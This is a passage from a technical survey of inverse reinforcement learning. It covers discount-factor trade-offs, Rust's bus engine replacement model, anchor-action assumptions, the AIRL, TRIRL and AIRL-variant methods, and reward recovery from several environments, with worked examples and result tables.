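Extra assumptions narrow the set of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, but they can make the set less stable. Researchers often assume that the reward depends only on the state. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli describe a two-step problem with two final states, in which the expert's action is very slightly more likely than the alternative to lead to the first. The expert must therefore value the first state at least as highly as the second. If a tiny estimation error makes the action look slightly less likely to lead to the first state, the observer draws the opposite conclusion. With rewards between −1 and 1, the true and estimated sets are then at least 1 apart, however small the error in the transition probabilities. Without the state-only assumption, small errors in these probabilities change the set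 only slightly.

All of these rates grow with the number of states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, found that no existing algorithm for estimating the reward set could handle large state spaces. Other recent work aims for a reward that transfers between environments and uses demonstrations from several of them. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains an algorithm with a guarantee for a finite number of demonstrations from multiple experts. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues let the learner choose where to request the next demonstration. It first cycles through all available environments to get a reliable estimate, then picks those that will most reduce its uncertainty about the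 reward. The guaranteed rate does not depend on the number of available environments.

### Learning with a shorter horizon

Many of the error bounds above get worse as γ approaches 1, which suggests that an observer with little data might do better by pretending that the expert is less patient. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this idea for an expert with discount factor γ₀ and a learner that uses a lower value, γ̂. They bound the value lost by following the learned policy instead of the expert's, measured with the true reward and γ₀:

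loss ≤ [2R/(1 − γ̂)²] √(log(n|Π|/2δ)/(2N)) + R(γ₀ − γ̂)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

N is the number of demonstrated choices and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ̂. The first term comes from estimating the reward with limited data, and it grows with γ̂. The second comes from planning with the wrong discount factor, and it falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀.

Lowering γ̂ from 0.99 to 0.9 when γ₀ is 0.99 reduces the factor 2R/(1 − γ̂)² from 20,000R to 200R, but raises the second term from 0 to 90R. No policy can lose more than 100R with rewards between 0 and R, so the formula is much more informative about the trade-off than about the size of the loss. The argument that |Π| grows with γ̂ also needs some restriction on the rewards. If r(s,a) can be anything, giving a reward of 1 to the actions a policy takes and 0 to all others makes that policy optimal at every discount factor.

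Experiments provide more direct evidence. Xu and colleagues ran two standard algorithms on four grid tasks, varying the number of demonstrations from an expert whose discount factor was 0.99. They trained on 80 per cent of the data with each of 20 discount factors and kept the one that best predicted the expert's actions in the rest. The best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks, whatever the amount of data. As the amount of data increased, it fell sharply and then gradually rose. The trade-off in the formula explains only the rise.

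Xu and colleagues counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. They did not measure the error in the recovered reward, and a discount factor that improves the policy can still distort that reward. In the environment where every step earns 1, an observer who has the correct action values of 100 but uses γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99 computes a reward of 100 − 90 = 10.

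## Bus engine replacement and the known-reward assumption

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) was an early attempt to infer rewards from one person's working decisions, and it also had difficulty with the discount factor. Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the city bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, he had to decide whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. He had to avoid both wasting money on early replacements and letting old engines break down. Rust wanted to infer from these decisions how costly Zurcher thought an ageing engine was.

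Zurcher supplied monthly odometer readings and repair records for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985. Rust fitted the model to 104 of the newer buses, which gave 8,156 monthly observations but only 60 engine replacements. Mileage at replacement ranged from 121,300 to 387,300.

### The model and its estimates

The state x is the mileage since the last engine replacement, in 90 bands of 5,000 miles. The two actions have these rewards:

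r(x, keep) = −c(x)

r(x, replace) = −RC − c(0)

Here c(x) is the monthly running cost, including the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down, and RC is the cost of a replacement. Subtracting the same amount from every reward would not change the choices, so Rust set c(0) to zero. In the main version of the model, c(x) rises linearly, which leaves two unknowns, RC and the slope. Gumbel shocks with α = 1 represent whatever Zurcher knew and Rust did not, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly or a shortage of free service bays. Without the shocks, the model would predict that Zurcher replaced every engine at the same mileage, which is inconsistent with the records.

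Rust's estimation method, the nested fixed-point algorithm, puts one calculation inside another:

1. Count how far the buses travel in a month, which gives the transition probabilities.
2. Choose trial values for RC and the slope.
3. In the inner loop, solve the Bellman equation for these values and compute the probability of replacement at each mileage.
4. In the outer loop, calculate how likely the model makes Zurcher's actual decisions, adjust RC and the slope to make them likelier, and return to the inner loop.

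On an IBM PC, each guess at RC and the slope took about four minutes.

For the newest buses, bought from 1979 onwards, Rust estimated a replacement cost of 11.7 in units of α. Choices determine rewards only relative to α, so Rust converted the result to dollars using the company's actual cost of $9,499 per engine, which makes one unit worth $810. On this scale, monthly running costs rise by about $3.90 for every 5,000 miles, with a standard error more than a third as large as the estimate. (Rust's text gives $3.75, but the published estimates work out at $3.91.) For the 1975 buses, the increase is $1.70. This difference in running costs explains why Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses about 57,600 miles sooner, although each replacement cost 25 per cent more.

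The softmax formula requires the shocks to be independent from month to month. Rust tested this and rejected it for the newest buses, but found no strong evidence against it for the 1975 ones. The shape of the cost curve was also uncertain, because straight, square-root, quadratic and cubic curves all fitted about equally well, even though some of them diverged sharply above 300,000 miles, where there were few observations. Rust showed Zurcher the replacement probabilities that the curves implied and asked which best described his behaviour. Zurcher picked the straight and square-root versions, in which the monthly replacement probability levels off at 7 or 8 per cent.

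### Why Rust set the discount factor

Rust set γ to 0.9999 a month, equivalent to an interest rate of about 0.1 per cent a year. Rust also fitted a myopic model with γ = 0, in which Zurcher considers only the current month's costs. An observer who treats action values as rewards gets the myopic model's estimates. To explain the same replacements, running costs in this model have to rise by about $126 a month for every 5,000 miles, 32 times as fast as with γ = 0.9999. An engine with 300,000 miles on it would then cost about $7,500 a month more to run than a new one, instead of about $235.

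Zurcher's decisions fit the patient model only slightly better than the myopic one, in which γ = 0. A test of the myopic model gives p-values of 0.03 for the newest buses and 0.05 for the 1975 buses. When Rust let running costs be any function of mileage, the two models fitted equally well. The better evidence against γ = 0 comes from outside the observed decisions. The myopic model implies that running costs rise implausibly fast with mileage, and Zurcher told Rust that they rise very slowly.

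Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, resolved some discrepancies in how researchers had processed the data and repeated Rust's six main tests of myopia. The estimates changed modestly, and the p-values hardly changed.

Raising the replacement cost and lowering γ both postpone replacements, so Rust could not estimate γ and the costs separately from the data. Changing γ to 0.98 or 0.999999 made almost no difference to the fit or to the other estimates. When he left γ free, its estimate tended to drift towards 1.

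Magnac and Thesmar proved that an analyst can recover γ from choices if they know of two states in which an action has the same short-term value, relative to a reference action, but different prospects. Any difference in behaviour between the two states must then come from the future, and the analyst can work out γ from its size. Rust's data contain no obvious pair like this, because mileage affects both the current running cost and the engine's prospects.

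The choice of γ affects Rust's predictions of how many engines the company would buy at different prices. For the 1975 buses, the patient and myopic models give the same prediction at the actual parts cost of $4,343, but the myopic model predicts more purchases at low prices and fewer at high ones.

### Estimation without repeated planning

Hotz and Miller's inversion, which turns choice probabilities into differences between action values, offers a way to avoid solving the planning problem for every guess. If Zurcher is acting optimally, his choice probabilities already reflect the solution. Rawat and Rust describe how the method works when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the mileage of an engine that Zurcher keeps and an indicator for replacement:

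1. Estimate π(a|s) from the frequency of each action in each state, and estimate the transition probabilities in the same way.
2. For each feature, compute the discounted total that the agent would accumulate from each state and action by following the estimated policy. This requires solving one set of linear equations per feature, and one more set for the future shocks.
3. Write Q as a weighted sum of the feature totals plus the total for the shocks, and find the weights that best explain the observed choices.

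None of these steps involves finding an optimal policy, and the second is done only once. But errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the weights. In 2002, Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed using the estimated weights to update the choice probabilities and then repeating the estimation. If the repetitions converge, they give the same weights as maximising the likelihood of the choices with Rust's algorithm.

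These errors are worst for rare actions, and none of the 104 buses had its engine replaced below 121,300 miles. Rust's estimates imply that Zurcher would replace a brand-new engine about once in 124,000 months. With a new engine, both actions lead to the same next states, so the gap in Q is the replacement cost of 11.7. No bus company could collect enough records to measure so small a probability directly, so an analyst has to smooth the frequencies or, like Rust, assume a shape for the cost curve.

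### Fixing the reward of one action

Both methods use a formula for the reward to supply what the choices leave open. Magnac and Thesmar's result needs no formula, because it fixes the payoffs of a reference action instead. Kang gives a version for an infinite horizon, with α = 1 and an anchor action whose reward is zero in every state:

1. *Relate V to the anchor.* The softmax rule gives V(s) = Q(s, anchor) − log π(anchor|s).
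2. *Use the known reward.* Since the anchor earns nothing immediately, its Bellman equation is Q(s, anchor) = γE[V(s′) | anchor].
3. *Solve for V.* Combining the two gives V(s) = γE[V(s′) | anchor] − log π(anchor|s). This is one linear equation for each state, with V as the only unknown, and γ < 1 guarantees a single bounded solution.
4. *Recover Q.* For every action, Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s).
5. *Recover the reward.* Subtracting the discounted next value gives r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)].

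If an agent rarely takes the anchor action in some state, it must have something much better to do there, so the state is worth more. The term −log π(anchor|s) measures how much more, and the equation for V adds up these amounts along the path the agent would follow if it kept taking the anchor action.

In the two-state example, γ is 0.9 and the agent stays 29 per cent of the time in A and 71 per cent of the time in B. Let "stay" be the anchor. Its true reward is 0 in A and 1 in B, so the equation for B needs an extra 1:

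V(A) = 0.9 V(A) + 1.24, so V(A) = 12.4

V(B) = 1 + 0.9 V(B) + 0.34, so V(B) = 13.4

Adding the logarithms of the choice probabilities gives the true action values. Subtracting the discounted next values from these gives the true rewards for moving, which are 0 from A and 1 from B.

An analyst who assumed that staying earns nothing in either state would drop the extra 1 and find V(B) = 3.4. The remaining steps then produce the rewards in the last column:

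| State and action | Observed probability | Reward, correct anchor | Reward, anchor set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 29% | 0 | 0 |
| A, move | 71% | 0 | 9 |
| B, stay | 71% | 1 | 0 |
| B, move | 29% | 1 | −9 |

The assumption is wrong by 1 in one state, but it makes V(B) and the reward for moving from B wrong by 10. The equation for V sums the anchor's discounted reward over an endless run of staying, which can multiply an error by up to 1/(1 − γ). The bound of (1 + γ)ε on the reward error assumed that the observer already knew the level of Q, and a wrong anchor can shift that level by a large amount. If the anchor's reward were wrong by the same amount in every state, every other reward would shift by only that amount.

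The level of Q and the reward therefore both depend on the anchor, but the gaps between action values within a state do not. Finding V and Q requires knowing where the anchor action leads, and finding another action's reward also requires knowing where that action leads. Both calculations use the discount factor. Suppose an analyst with the correct anchor wrongly believed that moving from A fails 10 per cent of the time. The analyst would still recover every action value exactly, but would compute a reward of 0.09 for moving from A instead of 0.

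### Whether the assumption is harmless

Kang calls the anchor assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", because it fixes the location of the reward without limiting the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". They write that if the anchor is wrong, the estimated rewards will not equal the true ones even though the model fits the choices perfectly, and the model's predictions under new conditions may be wrong.

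Kang is right about behaviour in the original environment. If no choice probability is zero, some reward function that gives the anchor a reward of zero reproduces the probabilities exactly. The choices therefore can't contradict the assumption that the anchor's reward is zero, and someone who only wants to reproduce them loses nothing by making it. But the assumption rules out some reward functions, including the true one in the two-state example, where staying in B earns 1. Anyone who wants to know what the agent values, or what it will do when conditions change, has to ask whether the anchor's reward is what the analyst assumed.

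Rust estimated the cost of replacing an engine but assumed that it was the same at every mileage, whereas Kang, who gives engine replacement in Rust's model as an example of an anchor, describes its cost as part of the specification. If γ is known, Rust's assumption and c(0) = 0 are just enough to determine the rewards, whatever the shape of the cost curve. One of Magnac and Thesmar's results helps explain why. The analyst can infer from choices how the agent compares two plans: taking some action now and the reference action next time, or taking the reference action both times. Zurcher's plans are to keep the engine now and replace it next month, or to replace it in both months. Both end with a new engine, so they differ only in the payoffs of these two months. If a replacement always costs the same amount, RC, the difference is RC − c(x). If it cost more at high mileage, perhaps because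 old engines had less scrap value, the analyst could mistake some of that increase for a change in running costs.

A wrong anchor does not affect predictions about adding a known bonus or charge, but it can spoil predictions about other changes. Suppose someone halves the reward for moving in the two-state example, whether it is positive or negative. Moving from B actually earns 0.5 instead of 1, so the agent stays there 78 per cent of the time instead of 71. The analyst with the wrong anchor believes that the reward for moving from B has changed from −9 to −4.5, and so predicts that the agent will stay less often, 61 per cent of the time.

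The two reward functions in the table differ by potential shaping. Halving the reward of one action in both functions halves their difference for that action only, so the difference is no longer potential shaping. It would still be potential shaping if every reward were halved, since half of a shaping term is also a shaping term.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues recount how economists established the general results. Aguirregabiria showed in 2010, for a finite-horizon model with two actions, that observed choices are enough to predict behaviour after a known addition to payoffs. In 2014, Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, and separately Norets and Tang, extended this result to infinite horizons. Both pairs also showed that observed choices are not enough to predict behaviour after a change in transition probabilities. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added many other cases, and showed, for example, that observed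 choices are generally not enough to predict what one group would do with another group's payoffs. They also found that some predictions become possible if the formula assumed for the reward is correct. Several economists have predicted the effects of more volatile market conditions, which change the transition probabilities. If their assumed formulas are right, most of these predictions do not depend on the remaining arbitrary assumptions. Predictions about welfare need stronger conditions than predictions about behaviour.

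Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrated the danger with a simulated firm that can enter or leave a market. To estimate such a model, an analyst usually sets the firm's fixed costs, entry cost or scrap value to zero. Setting the fixed costs to zero makes the firm look too profitable, so the estimated entry cost and scrap value have to be too high to explain its choices. The model still fits perfectly, but a subsidy that pays a percentage of the inflated entry cost looks too generous, and the model overpredicts how often the firm will enter and leave to collect it. Setting the scrap value to zero instead makes the estimated entry cost too low, or even negative, and the predicted effect of the subsidy can have the wrong sign. Real scrap values may be far from any fixed number. Using prices for new ships and for demolition, Kalouptsidi found in 2014 that scrap values vary dramatically in the shipping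 industry.

Some anchors are easier to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read fiction in instalments and can stop at any point. Lee and colleagues assume that a reader who stops gets nothing further from the story, now or later. This assumption is plausible, and it fixes the rewards for reading on. Where no action has a reward that can plausibly be assumed, an analyst can work with every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show how to compute the range of predictions that these reward functions allow. For a single number, such as the average effect of a policy on welfare, the range is an interval.

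## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and rewards that transfer

Economists usually separate the reward from potential shaping by assuming a value for the reward of one action, called the anchor action. In 2017, Fu and colleagues proposed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns the separation instead. They wanted a reward that would still produce good behaviour after the environment changed. AIRL needs an environment in which a learner can practise, but it doesn't need an anchor action or an estimate of the transition probabilities.

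### Scoring whole paths

AIRL grew out of the maximum-entropy method that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. Their model makes the probability of a whole path through the environment proportional to

(product of the transition probabilities along the path) × exp(total reward along the path)

The observer adjusts the rewards until the model makes the demonstrated paths as likely as possible.

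Cao and colleagues compared this formula with the path probabilities of a softmax agent, which are products of transition and choice probabilities. The two agree if every reward equals log π(a|s). The rewards of an agent that ignored the future would equal this up to a constant in each state. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the true rewards can also make the two agree, because choosing actions amounts to choosing a path, but they generally don't when transitions are random.

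Suppose an agent can choose a safe option with a reward of 0 or a gamble with equal chances of a win worth 3 and a loss worth −1. The gamble is worth 1 on average, so a softmax agent with α = 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time and wins half of its gambles. Given the true rewards, Ziebart's formula predicts that the agent gambles 91 per cent of the time and wins 98 per cent of those gambles, as if it could choose to win. To match the observed behaviour, the observer has to give wins and losses the same reward, 1 more than the safe option's. That 1 is the difference between the two options' action values, so the method has recovered part of the Q-function instead of the reward function.

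Ziebart's 2010 thesis replaced this model with maximum causal entropy, in which the demonstrator is a softmax agent. Fu and colleagues started from the maximum causal entropy model.

### What the classifier learns

AIRL repeats three steps:

1. The learner acts in the environment with its current policy π, which produces transitions (s, a, s′) to set beside the expert's.
2. A classifier learns to estimate the probability D that a transition came from the expert. It has the form D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f is a score that the classifier learns for each transition.
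3. The learner improves its policy, using log D − log(1 − D) as its reward.

Substituting the formula for D into this reward gives f − log π(a|s). On average, the second term is an entropy bonus, so the learner is training to become a softmax agent with reward f and α = 1.

Ideally, training ends when the learner behaves exactly like the expert. No classifier can then do better than D = 1/2 for every transition, which requires exp(f) = π(a|s). Since π is now the expert's policy,

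f = log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The score is therefore the advantage. Kang points out that the Hotz–Miller inversion extracts the same information from choice probabilities. When used as a reward, the advantage has the same weakness as the logarithm of the choice probabilities, which sent the agent to the wrong state in the two-state example after someone swapped the controls.

Fu and colleagues therefore split the score into two parts:

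f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is meant to be the reward, and the h terms are meant to absorb any shaping. If the true reward depends only on the state and transitions are deterministic, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), so setting g = r and h = V gives the right score.

In the two-state example, this solution is unique up to a constant. In A, the advantage is −1.24 for staying and −0.34 for moving to B. The scores for these two actions can differ only through γh(s′), so 0.9 × [h(B) − h(A)] = 0.9, and h is 1 higher in B than in A. Substituting this back, along with the advantages in B, shows that g(B) is exactly 1 higher than g(A), as in the true reward.

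### Four conditions for recovering the reward

Kang sets out four conditions that together guarantee that g is the true reward plus a constant:

1. *State-only reward.* The true reward depends only on the state, and the observer restricts g in the same way. If g could also depend on the action, then for any h at all, some g would make the total equal the advantage.
2. *Deterministic transitions.* Each action in a given state always leads to the same next state.
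3. *Connected states.* Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. Chains of links must join all the states, and every state must appear in the data as a next state.
4. *An exact optimum.* The learner matches the expert, and the score equals the advantage on every transition.

For the proof, let Δ = h − V and δ = g − r. Equating the score with the advantage gives δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0 for every transition. Two states that can follow the same state must therefore have the same Δ. Since the chains of links connect all states, Δ is a constant c. Substituting c for Δ gives δ = (1 − γ)c, so g = r + (1 − γ)c.

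The third condition fails on a grid where the agent has to move one square at every step. If we colour the grid like a chessboard, every move goes from white to black or back, so no link joins squares of different colours. With γ = 0.9, we could add 1.9 to the reward of every white square and subtract 1.9 from every black one without changing the agent's behaviour. If someone later let the agent stand still, it would receive an extra 1.9 under the altered reward for each step it waited on a white square.

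To see why the second condition matters, suppose the agent from the earlier example faces the same choice again after every outcome, with γ = 0.9. The states are "win", "loss" and "safe", with rewards of 3, −1 and 0. The agent now gambles 71 per cent of the time. The classifier's score for gambling must be the same whether the agent then wins or loses, because the probability of choosing to gamble is the same. So h must be equal for wins and losses, and the remaining equations give g = 1 for both and g = 0 for the safe outcome, up to a constant. AIRL can therefore reach an exact optimum with a reward that is the same for losing as for winning.

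If the chance of winning fell to 10 per cent, the expert would take the gamble 37 per cent of the time, but an agent trained on AIRL's reward would still take it 71 per cent of the time.

This example also contradicts one of Fu and colleagues' theorems. Their proof that AIRL recovers the reward assumes deterministic transitions, but a companion theorem does not. According to that theorem, if the states are connected, any state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour will produce the right behaviour in every other environment. In the repeated gamble, all three states are connected and the wrong reward explains the behaviour perfectly. The companion theorem's proof requires every possible next state to have the same potential, but with random transitions only the average potential has to be the same for every action.

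Kang discusses a fix, proposed by Zhan, Wu and colleagues in 2024, that replaces h(s′) with its expected value under a learned transition model. The score can now differ between wins and losses, so the true rewards of 3 and −1 become a possible answer. But 1 and 1, or 11 and −9, are also possible, since the gamble is worth 1 on average in each case. To recover the reward, the observer also needs an environment in which only a constant potential has the same expected next value under every action.

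Rawat and Rust object that economic applications rarely meet the first two conditions. In the bus engine model, for example, the replacement cost depends on the action, so a state-only reward can't represent it. With an anchor action, AIRL can recover rewards that depend on actions, but Kang shows that this still requires deterministic transitions.

### The moved wall and the disabled legs

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action in one state. The state-only version recovered this reward up to a constant, while a version that let g depend on the action returned a shaped reward. The transition probabilities were random, so the proof for deterministic environments does not apply. However, comparing the four actions in each of the 16 states gives 48 equations for only 15 differences in potential,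 so hardly any shaping is possible.

They then ran two transfer experiments. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training, the only way past a wall was on the left. For the test, they moved the wall so that the only way past was on the right. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and they then shrank and disabled its two front legs. In both experiments, they learned a reward in the original environment and used it to train a new policy in the changed one.

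"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compares AIRL with two other adversarial methods. GAN-GCL classifies whole trajectories instead of single transitions. GAIL does not try to recover a reward, so the paper transfers its policy directly. The table gives average scores over five runs, where higher is better.

| Method | What was transferred | Maze, moved wall | Ant, disabled legs |
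|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | State-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL | State-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL | State-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL | State-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL | Policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, AIRL's state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. Its state-action reward did slightly worse than GAIL's transferred policy, because it encouraged the agent to take the old path, which the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, but it scored less than half of what it did with the true reward. The other methods that learned from demonstrations failed to move the ant forwards. GAN-GCL performed poorly even in the original environments, so its results are little evidence about state-only rewards.

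Restricting the reward to states can make imitation worse when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one, compared with the expert's 1,811.

These scores measure behaviour, not the error in the reward itself. Geng and colleagues later measured that error for AIRL in their Deep PQR experiments.

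### Unstable training and newer methods

The fourth condition, an exact optimum, is hard to meet in practice. While the learner still differs from the expert, the classifier's best score includes the logarithm of the ratio between how often the expert and the learner visit each state. If the learner visits a state twice as often as the expert, every score there is too low by log 2, or 0.69. Fu and colleagues also noticed that the reward could "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy, which made the final reward hard to use for training a new agent from scratch. To reduce the problem, they trained the classifier on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

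How well the reward transfers also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared soft actor-critic, which adds its own entropy bonus, with proximal policy optimisation inside AIRL. Soft actor-critic imitated the expert faster but produced rewards that transferred poorly. In five tests with altered mazes and ants, learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation and then training the new policy with soft actor-critic gave the best results, which came close to those from training on the true reward.

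Zhang and colleagues prove that with soft actor-critic, the recovered reward partly depends on the expert's policy. Their proof assumes that the learner receives an entropy bonus and the expert does not, and this mismatch causes the dependence.

They also propose replacing the connectivity condition with a condition on the rank of the transition matrix under the expert's policy. The rank condition doesn't guarantee recovery, because averaging over the expert's actions discards the comparisons between actions that determine the potential. When γ is below 1, the averaged equation has a solution for any state-only error in the reward.

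A recent study of Arctic shipping supports the restriction to state-only rewards. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) trains a new agent on the reward learned by each of several methods and measures how often the agent reaches destinations held out of the training data. The success rate was about 81 per cent with the original state-only form of AIRL, 59 per cent with both another version of AIRL and a variant that also infers a hidden context, and 9 per cent with random behaviour. An agent trained on the output of GAIL's classifier succeeded 62 per cent of the time, although GAIL isn't designed to recover a reward.

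However, the ranking depended on the test. When the researchers used the learned rewards to reconstruct complete routes, a maximum causal entropy method without a classifier did best, with routes about three-quarters of the correct length. The second version of AIRL and the hidden-context variant produced routes 12 to 14 times the correct length.

Other recent methods abandon the contest between classifier and learner. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, update the reward in a way that guarantees that the likelihood of the expert's behaviour never falls. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a classifier's reward is only a local correction, which tells the current policy how to become more like the expert. Their method, TRIRL, builds up a single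 reward over many rounds:

1. Estimate how much more often the expert takes each action in each state than the learner does.
2. Move the reward part of the way towards the logarithm of this ratio, multiplied by a constant.
3. Improve the policy for the new reward, but allow only a small change.
4. Shorten the step taken in the reward so that the slightly changed policy is exactly optimal for it.

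Because the policy is optimal for the reward after every round, TRIRL doesn't have to solve a full planning problem each time. Diwan and colleagues tested it against AIRL on tasks that included the point maze and the ant with disabled legs. They scored each method's own policy, a new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward, and a new policy trained in the changed environment:

| Task | Method | Original policy | Retrained from scratch | Changed environment |
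|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | TRIRL | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Point maze | AIRL | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Ant | TRIRL | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Ant | AIRL | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

AIRL did far worse in the changed maze than it had in Fu and colleagues' experiment. Its scores averaged 0.06 with a spread of 0.64, which suggests that some runs succeeded and others failed badly. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, AIRL's original policy scored 0.68 and TRIRL's scored 0.49, but retraining from scratch reduced AIRL's score to 0.12 and TRIRL's only to 0.36.

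*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) addresses transfer to combinations of dynamics and goals that the learner has never seen together. It trains separate neural networks to represent the dynamics and the goal, so that each representation stays the same when the other factor changes. In simulated control and robotics tasks, this worked better than earlier transfer methods, though the learner still needed a little supervision in the new setting.

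More stable training does not remove the ambiguity in the reward. In a small grid world, TRIRL reproduced the expert's policy exactly, but it recovered the expert's reward only up to an ambiguity about which steps had earned it.

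## Observing the same agent in two environments

An observer who watches the same agent in two environments may not need to assume that the reward depends only on the state, as AIRL does, or to assume a value for the reward of one action, as economists usually do. Cao and colleagues proved that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. The environments can differ in transition probabilities, discount factor or both, but the reward must be the same.

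In one environment, the observer can add shaping with any potential Φ₁ to the true reward, and the result still fits the agent's choices. In a second environment, the same is true of any potential Φ₂. A reward that fits both environments must therefore differ from the true one by an amount that counts as shaping in both. For every state and action,

Φ₁(s) − γ₁E₁[Φ₁(s′)] = Φ₂(s) − γ₂E₂[Φ₂(s′)]

where E₁ and E₂ average over the next states in the first and second environments. Constant potentials always solve these equations. If they are the only solutions, the observer knows the reward up to a constant.

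### The two-state example with both sets of controls

Let the first environment be the original two-state example and the second be the one with swapped controls, where "stay" switches the state and "move" keeps it. With γ = 0.9 in both, the four equations are:

- "Stay" in A: 0.1Φ₁(A) = Φ₂(A) − 0.9Φ₂(B)
- "Move" in A: Φ₁(A) − 0.9Φ₁(B) = 0.1Φ₂(A)
- "Stay" in B: 0.1Φ₁(B) = Φ₂(B) − 0.9Φ₂(A)
- "Move" in B: Φ₁(B) − 0.9Φ₁(A) = 0.1Φ₂(B)

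Let D₁ = Φ₁(B) − Φ₁(A) and D₂ = Φ₂(B) − Φ₂(A). Subtracting the first equation from the third gives 0.1D₁ = 1.9D₂, and subtracting the second from the fourth gives 1.9D₁ = 0.1D₂. So D₁ is 19 times D₂, and D₂ is 19 times D₁, which is possible only if both are zero. Each potential is therefore constant, and the first equation makes the two constants equal. If the constant is c, the only change is that every reward rises by 0.1c.

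With only the first environment, any Φ₁ was allowed, including the one with Φ₁(A) = 10 and Φ₁(B) = −10. The second environment rules out this potential, which adds 1 to the reward for "stay" in A and 19 to the reward for "move" in A. The first two equations therefore require Φ₂(A) = 190 and Φ₂(B) = 210, but the third equation then fails because its left side is −1 and its right side is 39.

To find the reward itself, the observer solves a similar set of equations that also contains the choice probabilities:

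α log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = α log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)]

Each side is the reward for taking action a in state s. In the example's solution, V is 1 higher in B than in A in both environments, and the reward for either action in B is 1 higher than the reward for either action in A.

### The rank condition

Cao and colleagues gave no simple way to check whether two environments are different enough. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned Cao and colleagues' condition into one that a computer can check. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations in 2n unknowns, the values of Φ₁ and Φ₂ in each state. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of the equations are independent.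 In the two-state example, the required three of the four equations are independent. Rolland and colleagues also generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time.

Cao and colleagues tested the theorem on a random environment with 10 states and five actions, giving the learner the exact policy and transition probabilities. Using one policy, with γ = 0.95, the learner found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. After they added the policy of an agent with the same reward and γ = 0.25, the learner recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large. The remaining errors came from the numerical optimisation.

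Rolland and colleagues proved that two discount factors are enough to recover the reward only if constant potentials are the only ones whose expected next value is the same under every action. An observer who knows that the reward depends only on the state needs the same condition to recover it from one environment. The repeated gamble does not meet this condition, so watching a second agent with a different γ would not reveal that winning gives a higher reward than losing.

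In linear-quadratic control, a second discount factor is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The state is a number, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and the reward is a quadratic function of the current state and action. Cao and colleagues show that one agent's policy leaves two numbers in the reward undetermined, besides the constant. The policy of a second agent with a different γ determines both numbers, provided that the action affects the average next state.

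In the same setting, observers can sometimes test whether the reward depends only on the state. If the size of the noise is fixed, such a reward fits the policy only if the agent's average action exactly cancels the effect of the current state on the next one. An agent that corrects only half of its deviation from the centre must have a reward that penalises steering.

### Agents with a deadline

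A single environment can substitute for several if the agent has a deadline, because the agent's future gets shorter as the deadline approaches. Suppose the softmax agent in the original two-state example has two decisions left. At the last decision, Q equals the reward because nothing follows. The agent picks each action half the time, so both actions in a state have the same reward. One decision earlier, it chooses the action leading to B 71 per cent of the time, which implies a gap of 0.9 in Q. Since the immediate rewards are equal, dividing this gap by γ gives the difference between the values of B and A at the last decision. That difference is 1, so the reward in B must be 1 higher than in A.

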